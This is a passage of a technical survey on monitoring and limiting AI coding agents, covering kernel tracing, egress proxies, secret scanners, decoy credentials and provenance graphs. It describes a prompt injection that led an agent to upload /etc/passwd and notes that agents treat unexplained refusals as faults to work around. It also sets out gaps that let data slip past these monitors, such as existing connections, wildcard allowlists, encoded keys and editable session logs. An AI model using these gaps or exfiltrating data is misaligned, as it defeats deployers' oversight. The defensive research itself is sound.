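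An agent's work can also continue outside its process tree. For example, an agent may write a script that a scheduled job runs an hour later, and that job is not a descendant of the agent. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks files as well as processes. Any file the agent writes is marked, and so is any process that later reads it. In the paper's test, an independent script read a file that the agent's task had written and renamed. The application-level trace ended at the agent, while Agent-Warden linked the script to the agent in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on each of two machines.

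To make the log readable, the monitor must also work out which file each system call refers to. After opening `.env`, a program reads it through a file descriptor, so the kernel's record of the read might contain only the number 5. The monitor has to keep a record that 5 refers to `.env` in this process, and update it when the program closes the file, copies the descriptor or passes it to a child process. To resolve a relative path such as `../.env`, it also needs the process's current folder, and a container may use a different folder tree from its host. Agent-Warden attaches its marks to inodes, which stay the same when a file is renamed, but the marks disappear when the machine restarts or the kernel drops the inode from memory.

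### What the older recorders cost

Published measurements of the slowdown from Linux Audit vary widely. In *Linux audit performance impact*, a 2015 message to the project's mailing list, Viswanath reported that a system's rate of open and close calls fell from 200,000 per second to 3,000 when it audited those calls. At that rate, a test run that makes 3,000 such calls takes about a second longer. *APTSHIELD* (2021) found that turning on auditd lowered the overall score on a general benchmark by only about 0.3%.

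How much each system recorded probably explains most of this, since auditing adds very little overhead to a call that no rule selects. In *overhead of auditd*, on the same mailing list, Grubb (2019) advised being selective and warned that auditing every call by every program "will kill your system". A deployer could audit only program starts, new connections and opens of a few secret files. This keeps the overhead manageable, but the log will miss opens of any secret file that nobody thought to list.

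*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured how much audit tools slow a system when each logs about 80 types of system call, enough to reconstruct which files and processes influenced which. Auditd lost no events, but a benchmark that repeatedly starts a small program took about five times as long, and one that imitates a mail server's use of files took eight times as long. Sysdig, a widely used alternative, could record everything only after the researchers had slowed the benchmarks to about a third of their normal speed. A three-minute run of the mail benchmark produced 9 GB of records with Sysdig and 26 GB with auditd.

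A recorder that cannot keep up with system calls has to discard events or delay the programs it is recording. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied this choice by running a process on every core that made system calls as fast as it could. Sysdig lost about a third of the events on a machine with one core and more than 98% on machines with 32. Linux Audit lost nearly all events once the load reached 1% of the maximum. Sekar and colleagues saw no loss with auditd, but the two teams may have tested different settings and loads. When its queue is full, Linux Audit can make programs wait for a time before it starts discarding records.

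A coding agent can easily cause such a burst by compiling a large project, and the dropped events might include the opening of `.env`. A recorder should at least count the events it drops. Without that count, nobody can use the log to argue that the agent never opened a file.

Better designs avoid most of the loss. Jiang and colleagues built NoDrop, in which each thread has its own buffer and processes its own records when the buffer fills, so a busy process slows only itself. NoDrop lost no events and slowed applications by 6.58% on average compared with plain Linux. Sekar and colleagues used eBPF to build eAudit, a recorder with a compact format and two levels of buffers. It added 4.5% overhead on the benchmarks that had overwhelmed the older tools. Houssel and colleagues later tested eAudit and also found no lost events, but measured overheads of 5.9% for network work and 12% for file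 work. In the same comparison, four other research systems lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads.

Records also stay in memory for a time before anyone can act on them. Sekar and colleagues stopped their benchmarks at random moments and found between 52,000 and 88,000 unwritten records in Sysdig and auditd. They estimate that Sysdig needs at least 35 to 188 milliseconds to clear such a backlog, compared with about one millisecond for eAudit. This delay hardly matters if the agent takes several seconds between reading a file and sending data, but it matters more if a hostile program gains administrator rights, because the program can then stop the recorder and erase the records still in memory.

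### Newer probes

Current eBPF methods add much less overhead, partly because they filter events inside the kernel. Houssel and colleagues compared several ways of recording the same successful action, such as creating a file. Every method except security-module hooks needed two probes, one to read the arguments and one to check whether the action had succeeded.

| Extra processor time | Accepting connections | Creating files | Starting processes |
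|---|---|---|---|
| Security-module hook | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Kprobes at the start and end of the same check | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

Checking rules adds more delay than recording. *ActPlane* reports that an ordinary file open took 0.58 microseconds, rising to 1.24 with one rule loaded and 13.4 with a hundred. The last figure is a 23-fold increase, but an agent would have to open about 80,000 files to add one second of delay. In a replay of recorded agent actions with 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% overhead. Compiling the Linux kernel, which opens files and starts processes almost constantly, took up to 8.4% longer with a hundred rules.

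### AgentSight: joining the conversation to the kernel's record

Even a complete kernel log doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. AgentSight gets that information from the agent's traffic with the model. The traffic is encrypted on the network, but the agent program passes plain text to an encryption library before sending it and gets plain text back when a reply arrives. AgentSight copies the text at these points, using eBPF probes on the library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions, and reassembles the model's replies, which arrive in many small pieces. It doesn't need a proxy or the agent's cooperation.

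Other probes record program starts, file opens and connections. AgentSight then links these events to the model's replies using several clues. Take the `curl` command from the `.env` example:

- Ancestry: the agent program started a shell, and the shell started `curl`, so the connection belongs to the agent.
- Time: `curl` started within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's reply.
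- Arguments: the web address in the reply also appears among the arguments with which `curl` started.

All the clues agree in this example. But suppose the model asks for a test run, and one of the tests opens `.env` ten seconds later. The open falls outside the time window, and the model's reply didn't mention the file. Ancestry still shows that the agent's session caused the open, but not which reply led to it. If several sub-agents work in parallel, their replies may also fall within the same window. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues together "definitively establish" causes, but that claim is too strong for cases like these.

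They measured the cost on three tasks with Claude Code, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, so AgentSight's current documentation, also by Zheng and colleagues, gives it as less than 3%. Three runs are too few for such precision. In the code-writing task the whole difference is 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by a second between identical requests. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. Cui and colleagues, who measured Agent-Warden over 90 rounds without waiting for a model, found an overhead of 0.2% for one version, with a standard deviation of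 1.2 percentage points. A few runs of a monitor with low overhead could therefore easily show no overhead at all, or several times the true figure.

The runs are still enough to rule out a severalfold slowdown like that of full auditing with auditd. The compilation figure is probably the most informative, because compiling involves many system calls and relatively little waiting for the model. None of the figures include the time the second model takes to analyse a trace, because it runs in the background.

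### The alarm after the upload

Zheng and colleagues also tested AgentSight on a prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose instructions led the agent to a web page with hidden text. The agent followed the hidden text, read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts, and sent it to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged trace and gave it a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated task.

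The result shows that a model can recognise an attack when given the conversation and the system calls together. The test covered a single attack and no harmless sessions, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. The trace also ended with the upload, so the data had already been uploaded when the second model began its analysis.

For early detection, the analysis would have to start when the agent reads the file. The trace would then contain the web page's hidden text and show the agent opening a file that isn't needed to build a C project. But it would not yet include the most incriminating event, so the second model would have weaker evidence and would probably make more mistakes.

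The upload would also have to be held back during the review. An eBPF program cannot wait several seconds for a language model to respond, but it can restrict the agent's connections once the agent has opened `.env`, as the proxy did in the earlier example. The restriction would stay in place until the second model or a person lifts it. ActPlane can enforce a rule close to this one, using its labels and a security-module hook that refuses the connection.

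The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next. In a test of 38 rules from real software projects, the agent complied in 97.7% of the cases ActPlane caught when the error message gave the broken rule and the reason. With only the operating system's generic error, it complied in 31.4%. These results suggest that an agent often treats an unexplained refusal as a fault to work around. Most of the rules covered things like running tests before saving a change, so the figures may not apply to rules about secrets.

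A rule about new connections also misses data sent over existing ones. The agent program usually has a connection to the model provider open already, so the contents of `.env` can leave through it without another call to `connect`. If the provider must not receive the file, the monitor has to act before the file is opened. Linux's fanotify interface can hold an open request until an ordinary program allows or denies it. That would leave time for a slower check, but the agent would have to wait.

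### Open tools that observe or block

Many of the tools written for agents only observe. logira records program starts, file activity and connections for each run and saves them on the same machine. It has default rules for suspicious events, such as access to stored passwords, but never blocks anything. Its developer, melonattacker, wrote it after running Claude Code and Codex without confirmation prompts and finding no reliable record of what they had done (*Show HN*). iron-sensor, which Slipper announced as open source in *Your AI Agent Is Indistinguishable From Malware*, also records without blocking. Slipper's company sells a platform that also restricts outgoing traffic.

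Tetragon can observe processes or kill those that break a rule. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* recommends observing for at least a week before writing any blocking rules. A list of permitted addresses that suits a web server would stop a coding agent the first time it installed a package from somewhere new. The article would reserve killing for actions that no task should require, such as loading a kernel module. Killing also ends the agent's command without giving the agent a chance to try something permitted.

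Leash, from the security company StrongDM, checks file opens, connections and program starts against written policies and can refuse them. Starlog, a site that describes software projects, shows these checks refusing operations at tracepoints. A tracepoint cannot refuse an operation, so Leash presumably uses another kind of hook for blocking. Deployers should find out which kind of hook a tool uses before relying on it, since the hook determines whether the tool acts before a file opens or afterwards.

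Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes Vigil, a tool that attaches to the security-module hooks for opening a file, connecting and starting a program, and refuses any action involving a path or address on its blocklist. This works well for a known secret such as `.env`, but less well for connections, because a deployer rarely knows in advance which server address an attacker will send the data to.

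### What the kernel's record leaves out

The biggest gap in system call logs is the reason for an action. Slipper asked an agent to install and use 250 randomly chosen extensions, and iron-sensor recorded more than 16,000 events. The agent wrote ten scripts to a temporary folder, ran them and deleted them. In one case it wrote a script, made it executable and started it within three milliseconds. Malware often behaves this way, but Slipper reports that all of this was legitimate work. Rules written to catch malware on ordinary computers would therefore produce many false alarms if applied to coding agents.

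Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, reports that such software often cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's because both run under the developer's account. Process ancestry helps if the monitor can identify the agent's process, but the reason for a command still has to come from the conversation.

AgentSight can record an agent's conversation with its model only if it finds the encryption functions the agent uses. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's shared copy records nothing from them. AgentSight now searches the agent's program file for these functions. This method still fails for the code editor Cursor, whose encryption functions are hard to locate and whose messages use a format that AgentSight does not interpret. An agent that uses an unsupported library still leaves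 a record of its file access and network connections, but not of what it was asked to do.

The local log also omits work done on other machines. If an agent logs in to a remote server and reads a customer database there, the local kernel records only a connection and some encrypted traffic. The same applies when the model provider runs a web search or code on its own servers. Only the other machine's log can show which files the agent opened, and the deployer may have no right to see it. Even on the local machine, some kernel interfaces let a program read or send data without the usual system calls, though hooks lower in the kernel can cover them.

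Finally, a deployer needs administrator rights to install these probes. Hosted build services and serverless containers, which run code on a cloud company's machines, often do not grant these rights on the host. Houssel and colleagues note that `ptrace` is then the only one of these recording methods still available, despite its overhead. Without these rights, AgentSight falls back on snapshots of running processes and on the session files that agents such as Claude Code save. It also uses session files on macOS and Windows. Like other logs that an agent writes itself, these files miss what a test script does, and the agent can edit them.

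## Watching and limiting outbound network traffic

A deployer who cannot install kernel probes may still control the network. If a firewall blocks every other route, all traffic leaving the deployer's machine or network (egress) must go through the deployer's proxy, including anything a test script sends. The proxy can also run on a separate machine, where the agent cannot edit the proxy's log.

### From connection records to decrypted requests

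When `curl` uploads a file to a website, it first sends the site's name to a DNS server, which replies with a numerical address. It then connects to that address and begins a handshake to set up encryption. The handshake normally includes the site's name in readable form, because one address can serve many sites. After that, everything is encrypted, including the page requested and the file.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Main cost |
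|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Address, port, time, volume | Site name and content | Addresses change, so lists of them go out of date |
| DNS query | The name a program looked up | Whether the program then sent anything | Programs can use another DNS service or none |
| Server name in the handshake | The name the program gave | Content, and sometimes the real destination | Some newer connections encrypt the name |
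| Decrypting proxy | Full web address, method and content | Anything the program encrypted beforehand | The proxy handles passwords in readable form, and some programs reject it |

A connection record alone is rarely enough to tell whether a connection is harmful. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending data to an attacker both look like a connection to some address on port 443. DNS logs take few resources to keep and are easier to read. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions keeps a log of requested hostnames. A DNS server can also refuse to resolve unknown names before any connection opens.

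The server name is weaker evidence because the program sending the data chooses it. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's local sandbox could give a permitted name and still reach a different host. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test platform whose proxy rejects a connection if the name in the handshake doesn't match the permitted one or resolves to an internal address. The encrypted request also contains a name, which only a decrypting proxy can check.

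To decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the website's, and the deployer configures the agent's machine to trust that certificate. Programs that accept only certificates from a preset list will fail to connect. On a developer's laptop, the proxy could also read private email, so it makes sense to route only traffic from the agent's processes through it.

AgentBouncer's proxy holds each request until a stored rule, an earlier decision or a language model approves it. The model receives the request's web address and content, the task, and the agent's stated reason for the tool call. In one attack, a program tried to read a security configuration file and post it to a telemetry server. The model refused the upload in all four versions of the attack, but allowed the read in three because reading the file does no harm by itself.

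Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks on an agent doing ordinary programming tasks. AgentBouncer reduced their success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. With AgentSentinel, a monitor that kills a process after a suspicious event, 33.8% succeeded. In sessions without attacks, AgentBouncer blocked something in 3.4% of tool calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed as a result. It added 47 seconds and a third of a cent per task. These figures don't measure how well AgentBouncer detects uploads, because it also checks system calls and many of the attacks damaged files without sending anything.

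### Default-deny lists and approvals

Most deployers use a simpler method, a list of allowed destinations. Under default-deny egress, the proxy blocks every destination that isn't on the list. It checks each request before sending it, which takes almost no time, but somebody has to maintain the list. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error" and offers a preset list of common ones.

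In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy that allowed only listed network destinations, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy also made seven of the tasks impossible.

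The network list probably caused only a small part of the drop in success. Davidovich and colleagues also tested removing administrator rights alone, which reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's success from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding the other restrictions reduced it to 53.9%. Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0% without administrator rights, then rose to 74.9% with the other restrictions, which raised its costs by another half. The agents had not been told about the policy, so each restriction appeared to them as an ordinary error. ActPlane's results suggest that explaining the restrictions would have prevented some of the wasted attempts.

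Lists of allowed hosts also break some programs that contact only those hosts. In Claude Code's local sandbox, most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore the proxy settings, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host. The user can exempt such a command, but it then runs with the user's full access. Anthropic says that Bun, a package manager, has trouble with the cloud proxy.

A proxy can ask the user to approve an unlisted destination instead of refusing it. Docker's *Local policy* describes this for sandboxes that run agents on a developer's machine. Under the two stricter presets, the proxy blocks an unmatched request and asks the user for approval. Claude Code's sandbox also asks about each new host. The user decides before the request is sent, but the approval usually covers the host rather than the particular request. After a user approves a code host for the session, later uploads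 to it don't trigger a prompt.

Some agents let another model decide whether to allow an action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer that checks whether a request would exfiltrate data or search for credentials. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a classifier for calls that don't run in its sandbox, and notes that the classifier can wrongly allow or block a call. Neither document gives an error rate.

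### What the main agents allow by default

The vendors' descriptions are similar, but their defaults differ. Cursor's *Security & Network* states that its cloud agents have internet access by default and run every command without asking for approval. GitHub puts a firewall around its Copilot cloud agent.

| Agent and place | Default destinations | If a command needs another address |
|---|---|---|
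| Claude Code, local | Any, because the sandbox is off | With the sandbox on, the list starts empty and the user normally decides |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries, code hosts, cloud services and others on a "Trusted" list | Refused |
| Codex, local | None | The user decides |
| Codex, cloud | None once the agent starts; any during set-up | Refused |
| Cursor, local | A built-in list of package and language sites, among others | In the recommended mode, a classifier reviews running it outside the sandbox |
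| Cursor, cloud | Any | Nothing to refuse |
| Copilot, cloud | GitHub's own hosts and a list of package sources | Refused, with a warning in the pull request |

GitHub's warning is useful as an audit record because it includes both the blocked address and the command that made the request. The firewall has already stopped the request by the time the developer sees the warning while reviewing the code.

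These defaults have exceptions that a deployer could easily miss. Claude Code's local sandbox covers shell commands but not its web-fetching tool or MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools). GitHub's firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps. When Claude Code runs without permission prompts, the sandbox lets commands reach unlisted hosts unless the deployer has set a strict list. In Codex, turning on network access for local commands lets them reach any site on the internet unless the user separately enables the domain proxy.

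*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026) found that only some agents had even basic network filtering, and called for applying the same rules to shell commands, web browsing, email and other tools. Researchers have paid the subject little attention. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) placed only one paper under network egress control.

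### Why a permitted destination is the hard case

A coding agent needs package registries, code hosts and a model provider, and all of them accept uploads. Anyone can open an account at a code host or publish a package. A rule that allows one of these domains therefore allows uploads to a stranger's account as well as the deployer's. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can create a path for exfiltration.

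Cloud storage has the same problem. Cursor advises customers to allow only the exact address of Cursor's storage bucket on Amazon's cloud, because a wildcard for the region "opens egress to every bucket", including an attacker's. But Claude Code's Trusted list contains `*.amazonaws.com`, an even broader wildcard. Cursor's default list includes `*.googleapis.com` and `*.cloudflarestorage.com`, where Google's and Cloudflare's customers store files.

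A limit on the volume of outbound data would catch someone copying an entire database but not someone copying a password. An Amazon secret key is 40 characters long, and the headers of an ordinary web request are often several times that length. OpenAI lets cloud customers restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which are meant for retrieving information. This stops ordinary uploads, but a key is short enough to fit in the URL of a GET request. The restriction also blocks POST requests, which Git uses to fetch code over HTTPS.

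The model provider may also offer file storage, web search and code execution. *Who Grades the Agent?* points out that searches and code run by the provider never pass through the customer's proxy. The paper's platform sends model requests through a separate relay that, by default, forwards nothing else, so data can reach the provider only through the conversation itself.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports the same limit for ZTAC, a system that confines coding agents. Two attacks still succeeded because a confined process could both read a secret and post to an allowed address, and ZTAC doesn't examine how the data is encoded. One remedy is label tracking, as in Fides. The other is to keep any process from having both the secret and a way to send it out, which is hard if the test needs the secret and the fix has to be uploaded.

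### Rules about repositories and accounts

A more precise rule specifies the project as well as the site. If a rule in GitHub's firewall includes a path, the firewall allows only that path and those below it. Docker's rules can also match the request type and query, so a deployer could permit reading from a service but not writing to it. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that Cursor's sandbox ignores paths and matches only domains and IP addresses. Checking the path of encrypted traffic usually requires a proxy that decrypts it.

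Anthropic uses a dedicated proxy for GitHub in cloud sessions. Git can push only to the session's current working branch, and requests to GitHub's API can reach only repositories attached to the session. The proxy therefore blocks the agent from pushing the deployer's code to a stranger's repository. But if the attached repository is public, a key pushed to the permitted branch becomes public too, even though the destination is allowed.

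### Searching outgoing text for secrets

Secret scanners look for text that resembles a credential, such as a known prefix followed by the right number of random characters. A scanner in a decrypting proxy can hold an upload before it leaves, while one that searches saved logs reports the leak afterwards. A scanner placed between the agent program and the model provider can remove a key from the next request before the provider receives it.

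The published error rates come from files and web applications, not agents' traffic. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found that changing the character after a credential could make Gitleaks, a popular scanner, miss it. This happened with eight of 16 common endings. TruffleHog, another scanner, found 66.7% of credentials when each was alone in a file and 82.8% in realistic settings files. It found none of the Amazon keys when they were alone, but all when the matching secret key was present. An upload containing a single key would therefore be among the harder cases to detect.

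False alarms can be just as troublesome. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on production web applications, where SecretFinder produced 1,402 false positives. Another scanner, Titus, was correct in 78.4% of its reports but found only 20.6% of the credentials. All these scanners look for recognisable text, and *Names Are Not Objects* concludes that pattern scanning catches only careless or word-for-word leaks. A program can avoid matching the pattern by encoding the key before sending it.

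A deployer who knows a secret can search for its exact value, which should cause very few false alarms. Cursor does this for secrets that cloud customers mark as "Redacted". It rejects commits that contain these secrets and removes them from the model's tool calls, so they don't reach the model or the stored conversation. Searching for exact values does not protect customer records or forgotten passwords that nobody listed as secrets.

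### Credentials that the agent never holds

The deployer could keep the storage key from the `.env` example off the agent's machine by putting a placeholder in `.env` and giving the real key to a proxy outside that machine. When the test contacts the storage company, the request contains the placeholder, and the proxy checks the destination before substituting the real key. If the agent later uploads `.env` somewhere else, the upload contains only the placeholder.

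Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's machine that overwrites the authentication header of matching requests. Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, has a wrapper that starts Claude Code behind such a proxy, and LangChain offers a similar proxy for its sandboxes. Claude Code's local sandbox can mask environment variables, and on Linux it can also mask files, but masking requires an experimental setting that decrypts traffic.

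In Claude Code, each masked credential can have a list of hosts that may receive the real value. Without such a list, the proxy substitutes the real value on requests to every allowed host. If one of those hosts is a public code host, an agent could upload the placeholder there and the proxy might replace it with the real key in transit. Substitution alone is not enough for some services, such as Amazon, whose requests carry a signature calculated with the key. The proxy has to sign these requests again, which it cannot do for streaming uploads.

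This method prevents the theft of a key but doesn't by itself detect anything. A proxy could also raise an alarm whenever a placeholder is about to go to the wrong host. The agent can still use the key through the proxy, for example to download customer records from the storage service, so the deployer should limit what the key permits.

When a program must hold a real credential, a short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. According to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, its sandbox software fetches a GitHub token on the user's machine and fetches it again after 55 minutes by default, so it can pick up replacements automatically. Expiry helps if a thief finds the token in an old log, but it would have done little in Adversa's test, which took less than a minute. Codex's cloud service is stricter and removes configured secrets before the agent starts, which also means that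 tests run by the agent can't use them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but grants no access, and its issuer raises an alarm when someone uses it. If an agent tries the decoy on the deployer's own service, the alarm may come before any real data leaves. If the agent sends a file containing the decoy to an outsider, the alarm comes only when the outsider tries the credential, after the rest of the file has already left. A proxy that searches outgoing requests for the decoy's exact text could raise the alarm before the file is sent.

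*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detection when an attacker leaks one of several visible credentials at random. With m real credentials, k decoys and a detector that misses a leaked decoy with probability β, the chance is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

If a file holds one real key and three decoys, and 10% of decoy uses go undetected, the first credential an attacker tries has a 67.5% chance of raising an alert. This assumes that the attacker cannot tell the credentials apart, but decoys made from a template may have a recognizable prefix, length or checksum. An attacker who takes the whole file also gets the decoys, but whoever receives the file may never try them.

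Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on agents told to export protected records from a mock service. In two early sessions, a small model ignored every decoy, found a real key that the service leaked, and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put the decoy where the real key had been. The main experiment ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions, with another small model:

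| Condition | Records exported | Attacker detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed, decoy in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all the measured prevention, while the decoy alerted the defender to attempts. This detection rate is the highest for any method in this section, but the agents knew which pages to visit and had a reason to use the first key they found. A coding agent that reads a decoy in `.env` while fixing a test may have no reason to use it.

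The response can be fast. In a separate test on Google's cloud, a decoy login triggered an alarm, and the attacking client's first request was refused within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. All 100 legitimate requests from another client went through.

Legitimate agents can trigger decoys, even though decoys are thought to raise few false alarms because an honest user has no reason to touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the decoy on the debug page, used it instead and lost its access. A coding agent looking for a working configuration could plausibly do the same. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a reversible measure such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

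## Tracing an action back to its cause with provenance records

An alarm from a decoy or a proxy identifies a single event. The deployer still has to find out what led to it and whether the same data went anywhere else. System call logs often contain this information, but scattered over thousands of lines about different processes. A provenance graph joins those lines into a record of which processes, files and connections influenced which others.

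### Building the graph and searching it

*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes each event by who acted, what they acted on, when, and how. In the graph, processes, files and network connections are nodes, and each event is an edge between two nodes. In the diagrams below, arrows point in the direction that data or control moved, so when a process reads a file, the arrow goes from the file to the process.

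Suppose the log for the `.env` example contains six events:

```
1  .env           ->  agent program     (read)
2  agent program  ->  notes.txt         (write)
3  agent program  ->  shell             (start)
4  shell          ->  curl              (start)
5  README         ->  agent program     (read)
6  curl           ->  outside address   (send)
```

The deployer has noticed the connection at time 6 and wants to know its cause. King and Chen (2005), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, describe a backward search, which reads the log from the end:

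1. The search starts with the outside address. Event 6 leads there, so the search adds `curl`.
2. Event 5 leads to the agent program, which the search has not reached yet, so the search skips it.
3. Event 4 leads to `curl`, so the search adds the shell. Event 3 leads to the shell, so it adds the agent program.
4. Event 2 leads to `notes.txt`, which the search has not reached, so it skips this event too.
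5. Event 1 leads to the agent program, so the search adds `.env`.

The result is a chain from `.env` through the agent program, the shell and `curl` to the outside address. The README is not in the chain because the agent read it after starting the shell, too late to influence the command.

A forward search starts from `.env` and reads the log in chronological order, collecting everything the file may have influenced. It finds the same chain and also `notes.txt`, which may now contain a copy of the key. The deployer would want to check that file before declaring the incident over.

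King and Chen's tool, BackTracker, ran its search after an attack. It found the entry point in several real attacks on computers they had set up as bait. Recording the events added 9% to the running time of a demanding workload and produced 1.2 GB of logs a day.

### Recording from start-up to shutdown

If one event in a chain is missing from the log, a backward search stops there. Whole-system provenance is meant to prevent such gaps by recording every flow of information between processes and kernel objects, from startup to shutdown.

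PASS, one of the first such systems, required changes to 87 existing files of the Linux kernel. Hi-Fi was the first to use the kernel's security-module hooks, but it could not run alongside another security module such as SELinux. Its successor, LPM, removed that limitation but still changed 74 files. Nobody ported PASS or LPM to a newer kernel. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, which changes only nine files. Its developers kept it working across several kernel versions with a few hours of effort.

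CamFlow treats a process or file as a series of versions and starts a new version when the object receives information, so a version can depend only on earlier ones. Without versions, an agent that reads a file and later writes to it would create a loop in the graph, with each depending on the other. CamFlow also records network packets. If two machines both run it, an investigator can usually match a packet sent by one with the same packet received by the other, and so continue a search from the agent's laptop to a remote server, where an ordinary local log would end at the connection.

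Full recording added 2% to Linux kernel compile time and 11% to a mail-server benchmark. The slowest of the cloud benchmarks, an operation on the Redis database, lost 22% of its speed. An administrator can reduce the volume by recording only chosen programs or users, or only what a chosen file later influences. The last option suits a deployer who worries about one set of secrets, but it would not help much with a prompt injection, because the investigator then needs to know what influenced the agent.

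### How false links multiply

A complete graph can still contain false causal links. The kernel's record shows that a process read one file and later wrote another, but not whether anything from the first went into the second. To avoid missing a real link, investigators assume that each output of a process depends on everything the process read earlier. This works well for `curl`, which does one job and exits, but for a program that runs all day, it links each output to a long list of earlier inputs, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

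Suppose a developer leaves an agent program running and gives it three small tasks, clearing the conversation after each one:

```
1  test.py        ->  agent program
2  agent program  ->  test.py
3  .env           ->  agent program
4  agent program  ->  storage service
5  CHANGELOG.md   ->  agent program
6  agent program  ->  public bug tracker
```

| Output | Inputs that the graph links to it | Real links | False links |
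|---|---|---|---|
| `test.py`, at time 2 | `test.py` | 1 | 0 |
| Storage service, at time 4 | `test.py`, `.env` | 1 | 1 |
| Public bug tracker, at time 6 | `test.py`, `.env`, `CHANGELOG.md` | 1 | 2 |

Three of the six links are false, and one of them makes it look as if the agent leaked `.env` to a public site. With k tasks of this kind, the graph contains k(k + 1)/2 links, of which only k are real. A hundred tasks would produce 5,050 links, 4,950 of them false. The count is even higher if a process reads all its inputs before it writes anything. Li and colleagues note that m inputs and n outputs give up to m × n possible flows.

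In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu staged a case in which a user spent 29 minutes reading email and browsing the web with Firefox. One of the 14 emails led the user to download a malicious program. A backward search from that program produced a graph with 354 edges and 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. An investigator who chose the connection closest in time would have blamed Google. An older method, which cuts a process's history at each network read, reduced the graph to 145 edges but lost the path to the email.

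BEEP, a tool by Lee and colleagues, divides a long-running process into units. Such programs usually wait in a loop for requests and handle one on each pass. Lee and colleagues found this structure in all 94 programs they examined. BEEP locates the loops in trial runs, then modifies the program to log where each unit begins and ends and when one unit passes work to another. Tracing by unit reduced the graph to 23 edges and identified the right email and website. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

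A coding agent also runs in a loop, but a whole conversation is probably a better unit than a single turn, because a file that the agent read ten turns ago is still in the conversation and can influence its next command. In the example with three tasks, the links are false only because the developer cleared the conversation each time. If the tasks had shared a conversation, the kernel's record could not rule those links out, and the model might really have copied something from `.env` into the bug report.

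BEEP would not find the boundaries between conversations automatically, but an agent's developer knows where they are. *MPI* describes a method that uses annotations in a program to mark its high-level tasks. The method produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with less overhead.

### Keeping months of records

Investigators often need old logs. Li and colleagues cite a report that the most persistent intruders stay in a company's systems for an average of 188 days. A single machine can easily produce more than 1 GB of records a day, and a bank with 20,000 machines would produce about 70 petabytes a year, or nearly 10 GB per machine per day.

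Many provenance records are repeats. If a process reads the same file a thousand times and nobody changes the file in between, the first read is enough to show that the file may have influenced the process. Causality-preserving reduction removes the repeats. It keeps the shape of the graph but loses the number of reads, which an investigator might want when working out whether a process read a few records from a customer database or copied all of it.

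Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, go further and keep only what backward and forward searches need. They reduced the number of records by a factor of at least 4.5 and proved that the searches stay accurate. LogGC removes objects that can no longer influence anything, such as a temporary file that a program has deleted. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* reports that its method can reduce log space by a factor of ten. Ma, Zhai and colleagues, in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, discard redundant events inside the kernel, which also avoids the overhead of writing them to the log.

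Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, argue that the earlier work had shown only for particular attacks that a reduced log keeps enough evidence. They compared several log-reduction methods and found a trade-off between the space saved and the evidence kept. Temporary files probably matter more for coding agents than elsewhere, as the short-lived scripts in Slipper's test suggest.

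Even a graph built from a smaller log can be too large to read. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that a graph can have over a million edges, while managers who work with security monitoring products would like to receive 10 to 100.

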